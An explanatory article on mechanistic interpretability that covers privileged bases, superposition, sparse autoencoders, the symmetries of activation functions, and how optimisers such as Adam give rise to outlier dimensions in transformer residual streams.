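# Privileged bases and canonical feature dictionaries in neural networks

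## What are a basis, a feature and a dictionary?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from those numbers and the weights that produce them. To do so, researchers need to know which parts to break the numbers into, and two ideas bear on that choice. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's architecture or training process treats differently from other directions. A canonical feature dictionary is a single correct and complete list of the basic properties that a network represents. People often confuse the two ideas, which both use some linear algebra.

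### Activation vectors and their axes

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input. A list of two numbers is a point in a plane, and a list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A basis is a set of axes for such a space. It has as many directions as the space has dimensions, and every point has exactly one set of coordinates along them.

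A layer of two numbers might hold the point (3, −1) for some input. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the point stays where it is but its coordinates become about (1.41, −2.83).

The next layer's output need not change either. Suppose that layer computes twice the first number plus the second, which gives 5. Put its weights (2, 1) through the same change of axes and they become about 2.12 and −0.71, and the weighted sum of the new coordinates is again 5. In general, let M be the matrix that converts old coordinates into new ones, h the activation vector and W the weights of the next layer. Then

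$$(W M^{-1})(M h) = W h$$

so a network with M slipped in at one layer and undone at the next is, for every input, the same network.

That stops being true once something acts on the coordinates one at a time. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Researchers call it an elementwise nonlinearity because it acts on each coordinate separately. On the original axes, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). On the turned axes, it keeps the 1.41 and sets the −2.83 to zero, which gives a different point, (1, 1) in the original coordinates.

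### Two places in a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a running vector for each token from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as

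$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Every block takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another, as in the harmless case of the two-number example. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. It concluded that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The argument sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block, and later researchers have questioned whether the conclusion holds for trained models.

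Inside the MLP things are different. Its computation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where σ is an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. The first matrix spreads the stream's vector over a wider hidden layer, typically with four times as many coordinates as the stream has. Then σ acts on each coordinate by itself, and the second matrix brings the result back down. The coordinates of this hidden layer are the neurons, and they form a privileged basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind, since asking whether a single coordinate has a meaning makes little sense where any other axis would do as well.

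### More features than dimensions

A feature, as a working definition, is a property or variable that a network is said to represent, such as that a text is in French or that a sentence mentions a dog. Researchers disagree about what the word means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things the word can refer to, and attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement" about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a feature's "content", the property itself, from its "vehicle", whatever carries that property inside the network. Below, "feature" means the property and "feature direction" means the direction that carries it.

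Much of the field assumes that features have directions. Under this assumption, an activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the features present in the input, each multiplied by that feature's strength. If every feature direction lay along a neuron axis, we could find the features by examining the neurons one by one. This sometimes works, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

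The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Allowing a slight overlap makes room for more features, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n.

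*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates overlapping features with three feature directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the three readings before ReLU are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, the effect of one feature on the readings of the others. ReLU sets them to zero, so the strengths of all three features are recovered exactly from an activation vector of two numbers. If two features are present at strength 1, their readings both fall to one half. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this input from one with no features. The scheme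 is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important features in separate dimensions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

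Whether large language models do the same is less settled. Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues note that if two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues ruled out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1. On this account, researchers misread its polysemantic neurons, and most of the seemingly arbitrary packing of concepts in them was not arbitrary. Cammarata attributes the apparent incoherence of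 the later layers to flaws in the architecture, which weak tools made look worse.

### From a basis to a dictionary

If superposition occurs, a basis has too few directions to represent every feature, because it has only one per dimension. In a plane, a basis can include only two of the three feature directions above. Researchers therefore look for a dictionary, which is a list of directions, called atoms, whose weighted sums approximate the activation vectors. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the space has dimensions.

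The extra atoms have a price. In a basis each vector has one set of coordinates, and in an overcomplete dictionary it has infinitely many. The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights changes nothing. The weights (2, 0, 0) describe the same point as (3, 1, 1) or (0, −2, −2). Something has to pick one of these, and the usual rule is to prefer the description with the fewest non-zero weights, here (2, 0, 0). Those few weights are the sparse code of the vector. Sparse dictionary learning is the task of finding a dictionary D, and a code z for every activation vector h, such that

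$$h \approx D z \quad \text{with few non-zero entries in } z$$

Neuroscientists applied the method to photographs of natural scenes in the 1990s, before anyone used it on language models. The atoms they obtained resembled the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Finding the sparsest code for a vector exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Classical algorithms find approximate codes, but they run a new search for each vector, which is too slow for the billions of vectors a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small neural network that computes the code in one step. Bricken and colleagues also chose an SAE because a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE has about the same power as one of the model's MLP layers.

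An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector h, with n numbers, into a code z with m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n. The decoder turns the code back into an estimate of the original vector:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is ReLU or a similar function, so most entries of z can be exactly zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is an atom, and the columns together form the learned dictionary. A latent is one unit of the code, along with the encoder weights that activate it and the decoder column it contributes.

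Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the code. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstruction. Counting the non-zero entries would penalize them more directly, but small changes to the weights leave the count unchanged, so it would provide no gradient for training.

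Penalizing the sum causes two problems. First, halving every number in the code and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code any sparser. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one. Second, the penalty weakens latents that should be strongly active. Several newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations, setting the rest to zero.

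Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses dictionaries of 65,536 atoms for the 4,096-number vectors of the language model Qwen3.5-9B, with a budget of 128 active latents per vector.

The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, and the loss does not determine it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers SAEs with several dictionary sizes for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google's guide to the SAEs for one of those models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists widths from about 16,000 to a million latents and generally recommends one of the two middle sizes.

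The loss also doesn't depend on what the language model later does with the vector, so a latent is only a candidate feature. Researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly to find out what it responds to, but they have to change its value and watch the output to find out whether the model uses it.

### Canonical units

Bricken and colleagues thought it natural to suppose a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones are built, though they took no position on whether networks are really made of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) defined this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

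Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents coloured shapes, in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The "blue square" latent is not atomic, because it divides into "blue" and "square", yet the sparsity penalty favours it. A dictionary that could not express triangles would be incomplete. To be unique, a dictionary must be the only one that meets the same standard, ignoring trivial differences such as the order or scale of the atoms. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, while *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets out conditions under which a sparse dictionary would be the only efficient one.

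A layer has a privileged basis if it lacks full rotational symmetry, meaning that some rotations of its axes change the computation even when the neighbouring weights are adjusted to match. A canonical feature dictionary is a unique description of a model, the only list of atomic features that accounts for everything the model represents.

Published papers sometimes mix the two vocabularies. Leask and colleagues call the decoder directions of an SAE "privileged". De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) apply "canonical" to coordinate axes in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They mean that a model's own axes line up with other models, brain recordings and linguistic properties better than randomly rotated axes do, but less well than the best rotation they could find.

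## What makes a basis privileged, and what does that settle?

A layer's symmetries are the changes of coordinates that leave the network's output the same for every input, once the neighbouring weights change to match. The fewer symmetries a layer has, the more its architecture singles out particular axes. The operations between one weight matrix and the next determine how many symmetries the layer has.

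### Linear reads and writes

Take the residual stream of a transformer and leave out normalisation for now. Pick any invertible matrix M and multiply each token's initial vector by it. Replace every matrix that reads from the stream, W_in, with W_in M⁻¹, and every matrix that writes to it, W_out, with M W_out. If F stands for whatever a block does between reading and writing, the block now computes

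$$M h + M W_{\text{out}}\,F(W_{\text{in}} M^{-1} M h) = M\,\big(h + W_{\text{out}}\,F(W_{\text{in}} h)\big)$$

The stream holds Mh instead of h at every depth. F receives the same input as before, so this works for any nonlinear F. The last matrix also reads from the stream to produce predictions, so its M⁻¹ cancels the remaining M.

M has to be the same at every depth, because the residual stream carries vectors forward by addition, but it need not be a rotation. It can stretch the axes and change the angles between them, so even the angle between two feature directions depends on the arbitrary choice of M.

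### Normalisation

Real transformers rescale the stream before each block reads it. Many use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Apart from a constant, that means dividing the vector by its length. Suppose we change coordinates with M before this step and try to undo the change with a matrix B after it. For every h we need

$$B\,\frac{M h}{\lVert M h\rVert} = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

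so BMh must always be a multiple of h. Only a multiple of the identity matrix does that to every vector, which means that M must multiply all lengths by the same factor. Apart from a change of overall scale, M can only be a rotation or a reflection. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, relies on this freedom to rotate the stream.

In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. Whether the gains privilege the coordinate axes depends on whether an equivalent network must keep the same format, with one gain per coordinate, or only compute the same function. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, requires the same format. The only changes of coordinates available are then permutations and sign flips, provided that no two coordinates have the same gains throughout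 the network, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. But multiplying by the gains is linear, so we can move them into the next matrix without changing the function, and all rotations and reflections are then available again.

LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction along which all coordinates are equal. Every block ignores this direction, because the subtraction removes it from the block's input. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes the subtraction as a matrix, which the neighbouring linear layers can absorb, leaving RMSNorm.

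Sweeney tested the stricter symmetries on real models. Random permutations and sign flips of the residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, changed the output scores of five RMSNorm models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. In GPT-2, which uses the original LayerNorm, random sign flips changed the output scores by more than 100.

The architecture therefore gives the residual stream no privileged basis, even with the normalisation that Elhage and colleagues set aside. Training can still favour some axes, for instance through the optimiser.

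### ReLU

When a ReLU sits between the two matrices, changing the coordinates with A before it and undoing the change with B after it can alter the result. The 45-degree turn from the previous section is an example. In the original coordinates, ReLU turns the input (1, −1) into (1, 0), and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). On the turned axes, the same two inputs have coordinates (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0) because neither has a positive coordinate. No matrix or other function applied afterwards can recover the two different outputs from this one point.

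Some other changes of basis don't affect the result. If we swap the two coordinates, then multiply the new first one by 3 and the new second one by 2, the input (1, −1) becomes (−3, 2), and ReLU makes it (0, 2). Undoing the scaling and the swap gives (1, 0), as before.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which matrices are harmless. The condition is that, for some B and every x,

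$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A x) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Suppose one row of A mixes two coordinates, so that a new coordinate is a·x₁ + b·x₂ with a and b both non-zero. The slope of the left side with respect to x₁ is a when this sum is positive and zero when it is negative, so if we hold x₁ at a positive value and vary x₂, the slope changes. The slope of the right side is a fixed entry of B, because x₁ stays positive. The two sides can't agree, so each new coordinate must come from a single old one. Its multiplier must be positive, since ReLU(−x) is non-zero only where ReLU(x) is zero. That leaves permutations and rescalings of each coordinate by its own positive multiplier.

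Similar reasoning covers other common functions, including leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

| Between the two matrices | Changes that the neighbouring weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Nothing nonlinear | Any invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm, with gains moved into the next matrix | Rotations and reflections |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings |
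| tanh | Permutations and sign flips |
| GELU or sigmoid | Permutations |

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the result on a small image classifier. They changed the coordinates just before one ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation.

Sorting activation functions by their symmetries doesn't show how strongly they break the symmetries they lack. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.9 is almost linear, yet it has the same symmetries as one that multiplies them by 0.1. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 16-layer residual networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They found the input direction each weight matrix amplifies most, and measured how well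 these directions agreed between neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.26 with no nonlinearity, 0.27 with the 0.9 leaky ReLU, 0.91 with the 0.1 version and 0.96 with ReLU. It was 0.44 with a nonlinear function that changes only a vector's length, and so keeps full rotational symmetry.

The proposed explanation is that, without a nonlinearity, the layers' coordinate systems can rotate relative to one another without raising the loss. In a single run that started from very small weights, the main directions in the linear network rotated by 83 to 90 degrees between the first and fifteenth epochs, compared with 15 to 31 degrees in the ReLU network.

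### Moving the axes

In nearly all networks the nonlinearity acts along the standard coordinates, which are the numbers as the computer stores them. If activations line up with those coordinates, we can't tell whether the nonlinearity is the cause. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by applying tanh along other axes. For perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ of length one, the function is

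$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh(x \cdot b_i)\, b_i$$

Bird's main example is an autoencoder that compresses MNIST images into a narrow layer of 24 neurons and then reconstructs them. Bird counts 48 privileged directions, two for each of the 24 rotated axes, because tanh treats positive and negative values alike.

The rest of the design removes other things that could favour an axis. Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum because optimisers such as Adam treat each coordinate separately. The network was trained to reconstruct images because class labels would impose their own axes at the output. Bird recorded the activation vectors before the tanh, so the tanh could not have shaped them directly and any pattern had to come from the learned weights.

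The method rotates a "spotlight" direction through a full circle in the plane of two privileged directions. At each angle, Bird measured the share of activation vectors within about 26 degrees of the spotlight. If the vectors cluster around the privileged directions, this share peaks every 90 degrees.

Before training, the share was close to zero at all angles. After training, it rose near the privileged directions and fell between them. The peaks contained around 90% of the test images in some planes and almost none in many others. Most of the data had therefore gathered around a few of the 48 directions, which Bird suggests may mean that the layer had more neurons than it needed. In a second network, with 10 neurons and 20 directions, Bird also swept the spotlight through random planes and through planes of the standard coordinates. Neither produced the oscillation, though the standard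 coordinates gave one small peak.

Activations sometimes gathered between the privileged directions instead of on them. Bird also built versions of tanh with other numbers of evenly spaced directions. With 25 directions in 24 dimensions, the activations in the smaller models lay as far from the directions as possible. With 40 directions in 10 dimensions, they clustered around the directions. With 96 in 24 dimensions, they again lay away from them, though only a much wider spotlight could detect this. The choice of directions clearly influenced where the activations lay, but it was not enough to predict whether they would lie on the directions or between them.

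These are small, fully connected autoencoders with narrow layers of 10 or 24 neurons, and Bird shows plots of individual networks rather than averages over many runs. Godfrey and colleagues tested a larger network, the image classifier ResNet-50. They counted how many units matched a visual concept from a fixed list, then rotated the axes and counted again. In the ordinary network, the count fell as they rotated further. In a version trained without the ReLU at the output of each block, rotation made no difference, but that version had far fewer matching units to begin with.

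### Layers that multiply

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers that do without functions such as ReLU. Hidden unit a of a bilinear MLP computes two weighted sums of the input, with weights w_a and v_a, and multiplies them together. Output k adds up the hidden units with weights p:

$$y_k = \sum_a p_{ka}\,(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\, x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_a p_{ka}\, w_{ai}\, v_{aj}$$

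B is a third-order tensor, a three-way table with one number for each output and each pair of inputs. It describes the layer completely, but the hidden units don't appear in it because the sum over a removes them. Bilinear layers perform almost as well in language models as the gated layers in current use.

Different hidden units can compute the same function. Suppose a layer computes x₁² + x₂². It might have one unit that squares x₁ and another that squares x₂, or it might have units that square x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each with an output weight of one half. Both layers give the same output for every input, so the function doesn't determine which pair of units is the right one. With tanh units, it generally does. Sweeney cites a 1992 proof by Sussmann that, in a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and no redundant ones, the function determines the units up to order and sign.

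Even so, the hidden layer of a bilinear MLP has a privileged basis, because the multiplication acts on each unit separately, as ReLU does. Suppose two units compute s₁t₁ and s₂t₂, where each s and t is a weighted sum of the inputs. If we rotate (s₁, s₂) and (t₁, t₂) by 45 degrees before multiplying, the products contain cross terms such as s₁t₂. A later matrix can recover the sum s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ from these products, but not s₁t₁ and s₂t₂ separately. The tensor lets a researcher ignore the hidden units, but it doesn't make every set of axes in the hidden layer equivalent.

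The researcher then has to choose something else to look at. Pearce and colleagues pick an output direction, such as the one for the digit 5, which reduces the table to a symmetric matrix Q. They split Q into perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, so that the output in that direction is

$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2$$

In digit classifiers, the most important eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and the top one had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs. The decomposition into eigenvectors is unique only if the eigenvalues differ. For x₁² + x₂² they are equal, so any perpendicular pair of directions gives a valid decomposition. Eigenvectors also change if we stretch the input space, so they depend on a fixed measure of length, such as the one RMSNorm provides.

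Digit classifiers have natural output directions, one per digit. Deeper models don't, so Pearce and colleagues took the directions for those models from sparse autoencoders, which makes the analysis depend on a learned dictionary again. A related method, higher-order singular value decomposition, doesn't need output directions in advance. But the directions it finds, like eigenvectors, must be perpendicular, and features in superposition overlap. Pearce and colleagues expect this constraint to limit what eigenvectors can show in some cases. An eigenvector also isn't guaranteed to respond to only one thing.

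### What the axes leave open

For a ReLU layer, the symmetries are enough to recover the axes. Godfrey and colleagues proved that if permutations and positive rescalings map a finite set of directions to itself, every direction in the set lies along an axis. A direction with two non-zero coordinates can't belong to such a set, because rescaling one coordinate by different factors produces infinitely many directions. This argument fails for GELU because rescaling isn't one of its symmetries. Swapping two coordinates also leaves the diagonal (1, 1) unchanged, so the axes of a GELU layer are special because of how the function acts, not because of its symmetries alone.

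In either case we get a finite set of axes, with no natural order and, for ReLU, no natural scale. A layer has the same privileged basis before and after training, even though its neurons need not represent anything when its weights are random. Any meaning an axis has must therefore come from the learned weights and the data. Bird looked at hand-picked axes in a network trained on small colour photographs. One seemed to separate woodland scenes from sea and sky, but some of the others showed no such pattern.

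The number of axes equals the width of the layer, which an engineer chooses in advance, so we can't infer the number of features from it. Directions between the axes can still matter to the rest of the network, because the matrix after a ReLU computes weighted sums of neurons. For activation vectors of a given length, a row with weights (2, 1) responds most strongly to those along (2, 1), which is not an axis. ReLU restricts how a layer can produce its activation vector, but not which directions later layers can use. Elhage and colleagues write that a privileged basis "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned".

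## Do privileged axes coincide with features?

Two ReLU neurons are enough to show that the next layer can read a quantity that lies on neither neuron's axis. Let the input be a single number x, and let the neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). For x = 3 the layer holds (3, 0), and for x = −3 it holds (0, 3). Suppose the next layer has a single row of weights, (1, 1). It receives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

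The layer has a privileged basis of two axes, but the direction that carries |x| is the diagonal between them.

The other diagonal, (1, −1), carries x, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The layer therefore preserves the sign of the input, but the next layer receives 3 whether the input is 3 or −3, so it can't distinguish them. This can't be inferred from the activation vectors alone. Each vector lies on one of the two axes, so the axes form a perfect sparse dictionary with one active atom per input, and a sparse autoencoder's loss would be lower for the axes than for the diagonal.

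The same thing happens with more neurons. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and ten neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9). The next layer can combine them into an approximate square:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\sum_{k=1}^{9} \mathrm{ReLU}(x-k) \approx x^2$$

The sum is exact at whole numbers. For x = 3, it is 3 + 2·2 + 2·1 = 9. Between whole numbers, it is too high by at most a quarter. The next layer reads a single direction, (1, 2, 2, …, 2), which is at least 70 degrees away from every axis. Changes along the nine dimensions perpendicular to this direction don't affect the output. For instance, raising the second neuron by 1 and lowering the third by 1 leaves the sum unchanged.

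In this small network, we can find the direction from the next layer's weights. This becomes harder when a layer computes many functions at once using shared neurons, because the next weight matrix then has many rows, and no row has to match a single function.

The neurons in these examples are still steps in the calculation. If we delete ReLU(−x) from the first network, its output is zero for every negative input. Testing what the network uses by deleting parts of it therefore identifies both neurons, while testing which differences between activation vectors affect the next layer identifies only |x|. Both results are accurate, so "used" is ambiguous even in a network of two neurons, and a good description of the activations can differ from a good description of what the model does with them.

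### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

An axis can also be special when no feature is apparent on it. The best-known example is in the residual stream, where the architecture privileges no axis. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the stream, called outlier dimensions, hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why such large values appear on single coordinates. If a model's axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would point in a random direction, and each coordinate of a d-dimensional stream would get roughly 1/√d of the feature's size. Their 200-million-parameter model had 1,280 residual dimensions, so each share would be about 1/36. They counted a value as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6, and a typical layer had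 between 20 and 60 dimensions with outliers.

To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers in a list are far larger than the rest:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2\right)^2}$$

The coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and so do those of a sum of random directions. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so a stream with arbitrary axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. A vector of 1,280 numbers with all its length on one coordinate has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. A kurtosis well above 3 shows that some axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that none are, because features with normally distributed strengths could also produce it.

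The trained model scored far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same activation vectors, the score fell to almost exactly 3.

To find the cause of the outliers, they replaced LayerNorm with a form of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector and so treats all directions alike. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were if anything slightly stronger, which ruled out normalisation as the sole cause.

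Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated every matrix in the trained model that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it differs between two training runs with different random seeds.

They also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, a single rotation separated the residual stream from the coordinates in which all the layers computed. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and in both, the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3.

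In the shared-rotation model, the outliers still appeared in the coordinates in which the layers worked, about as strongly as in the ordinary model. Independent rotations left only small traces of them, mostly in early layers. So the effect depends on many layers sharing one set of coordinates, and it arises in the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights. This suggested that the cause was the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. They were cautious because they had reached this conclusion by elimination, and some unknown mechanism might also contribute.

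### Why Adam depends on the axes

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient, m, and one of its squared gradient, v. It then changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Because each weight has its own v, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

If two weights have gradients 3 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves along (3, 0.1), ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign. Adam's first step divides each coordinate by its absolute value, so it moves along (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, as in the earlier examples, the gradient's coordinates become about (2.19, −2.05). Adam then moves along (1, −1) on the turned axes, which is about (1.41, 0) on the original ones. Unlike gradient descent's step, Adam's depends on the choice of axes.

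*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) sorts optimisers by whether they follow the same path after a rotation of the axes. Gradient descent does, with or without momentum. So do Muon and Shampoo, which rescale whole matrices, and a version of Adam with one shared average for all weights. Standard Adam, RMSProp and Lion do not. Adam's path is unaffected only if the change of axes reorders coordinates or flips their signs.

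Singh tested this inside attention heads, where the scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change the model's function. Pairs of models that initially differed only by such rotations remained equivalent under gradient descent, apart from numerical noise. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%. An optimiser can therefore make particular axes matter even when the loss doesn't depend on them. The experiment doesn't show that Adam produces large outliers in the residual stream, because it only concerns coordinates inside attention heads.

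### Is Adam the whole explanation?

Elhage and colleagues did not directly compare Adam with stochastic gradient descent. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) did so in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, using a language model with 12 million parameters trained on short children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the model's residual stream activations rose above 100. It stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus concluded that Adam was the primary cause of the privileged basis.

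But gradient descent differs from Adam both in how it treats the axes and in using one step size for all coordinates. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) built an optimiser called OrthoAdam in *From Attention to Activation*. It rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule and rotates the resulting step back, so it keeps Adam's method but no longer applies it along the coordinates of the weights.

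They combined it with two changes to the architecture. One was a normalisation with a single gain instead of one gain per coordinate. The other was a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The ordinary softmax makes the weights add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something, and it usually attends to the first token. The modified version lets the total fall below one. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and obtained these values for ordinary kurtosis, where 3 is normal:

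| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | ordinary | 264 |
| Adam | single gain | modified | 140 |
| RMSProp | single gain | modified | 71 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | single gain | modified | 5 |
| OrthoAdam | single gain | modified | 3 |
| OrthoAdam | single gain | ordinary | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | one gain per coordinate | modified | 381 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when combined with both other changes. Adam's dependence on the axes is therefore an important cause, but removing it isn't enough. Per-coordinate gains are a plausible second cause. After training, we can merge them into the next matrix without changing the function, but during training each gain is a separate parameter attached to one coordinate.

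The effect of the softmax is harder to interpret. In longer runs with the single gain and the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis at later tokens from 142 to 20 in GPT-2, but kurtosis at the first token was still 446. In a Llama 2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference at any position.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 1.4 billion parameters, in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained with Adam had an excess kurtosis of 1,819. Using Muon for most of the weights but keeping Adam for the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) lowered this only to 1,575. Using Muon throughout still left it at 361. With Muon, a single gain and an extra matrix next to the embeddings to spread out their outliers, the excess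 kurtosis was 0.04, and it stayed near zero in a run of a trillion tokens.

Park and colleagues' models still attended heavily to the first token, so such attention doesn't by itself produce outliers. Not every training recipe therefore needs the modified softmax to prevent them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, still names adaptive optimisers such as Adam as a primary source of outliers, but notes that Muon alone is not enough to prevent them.

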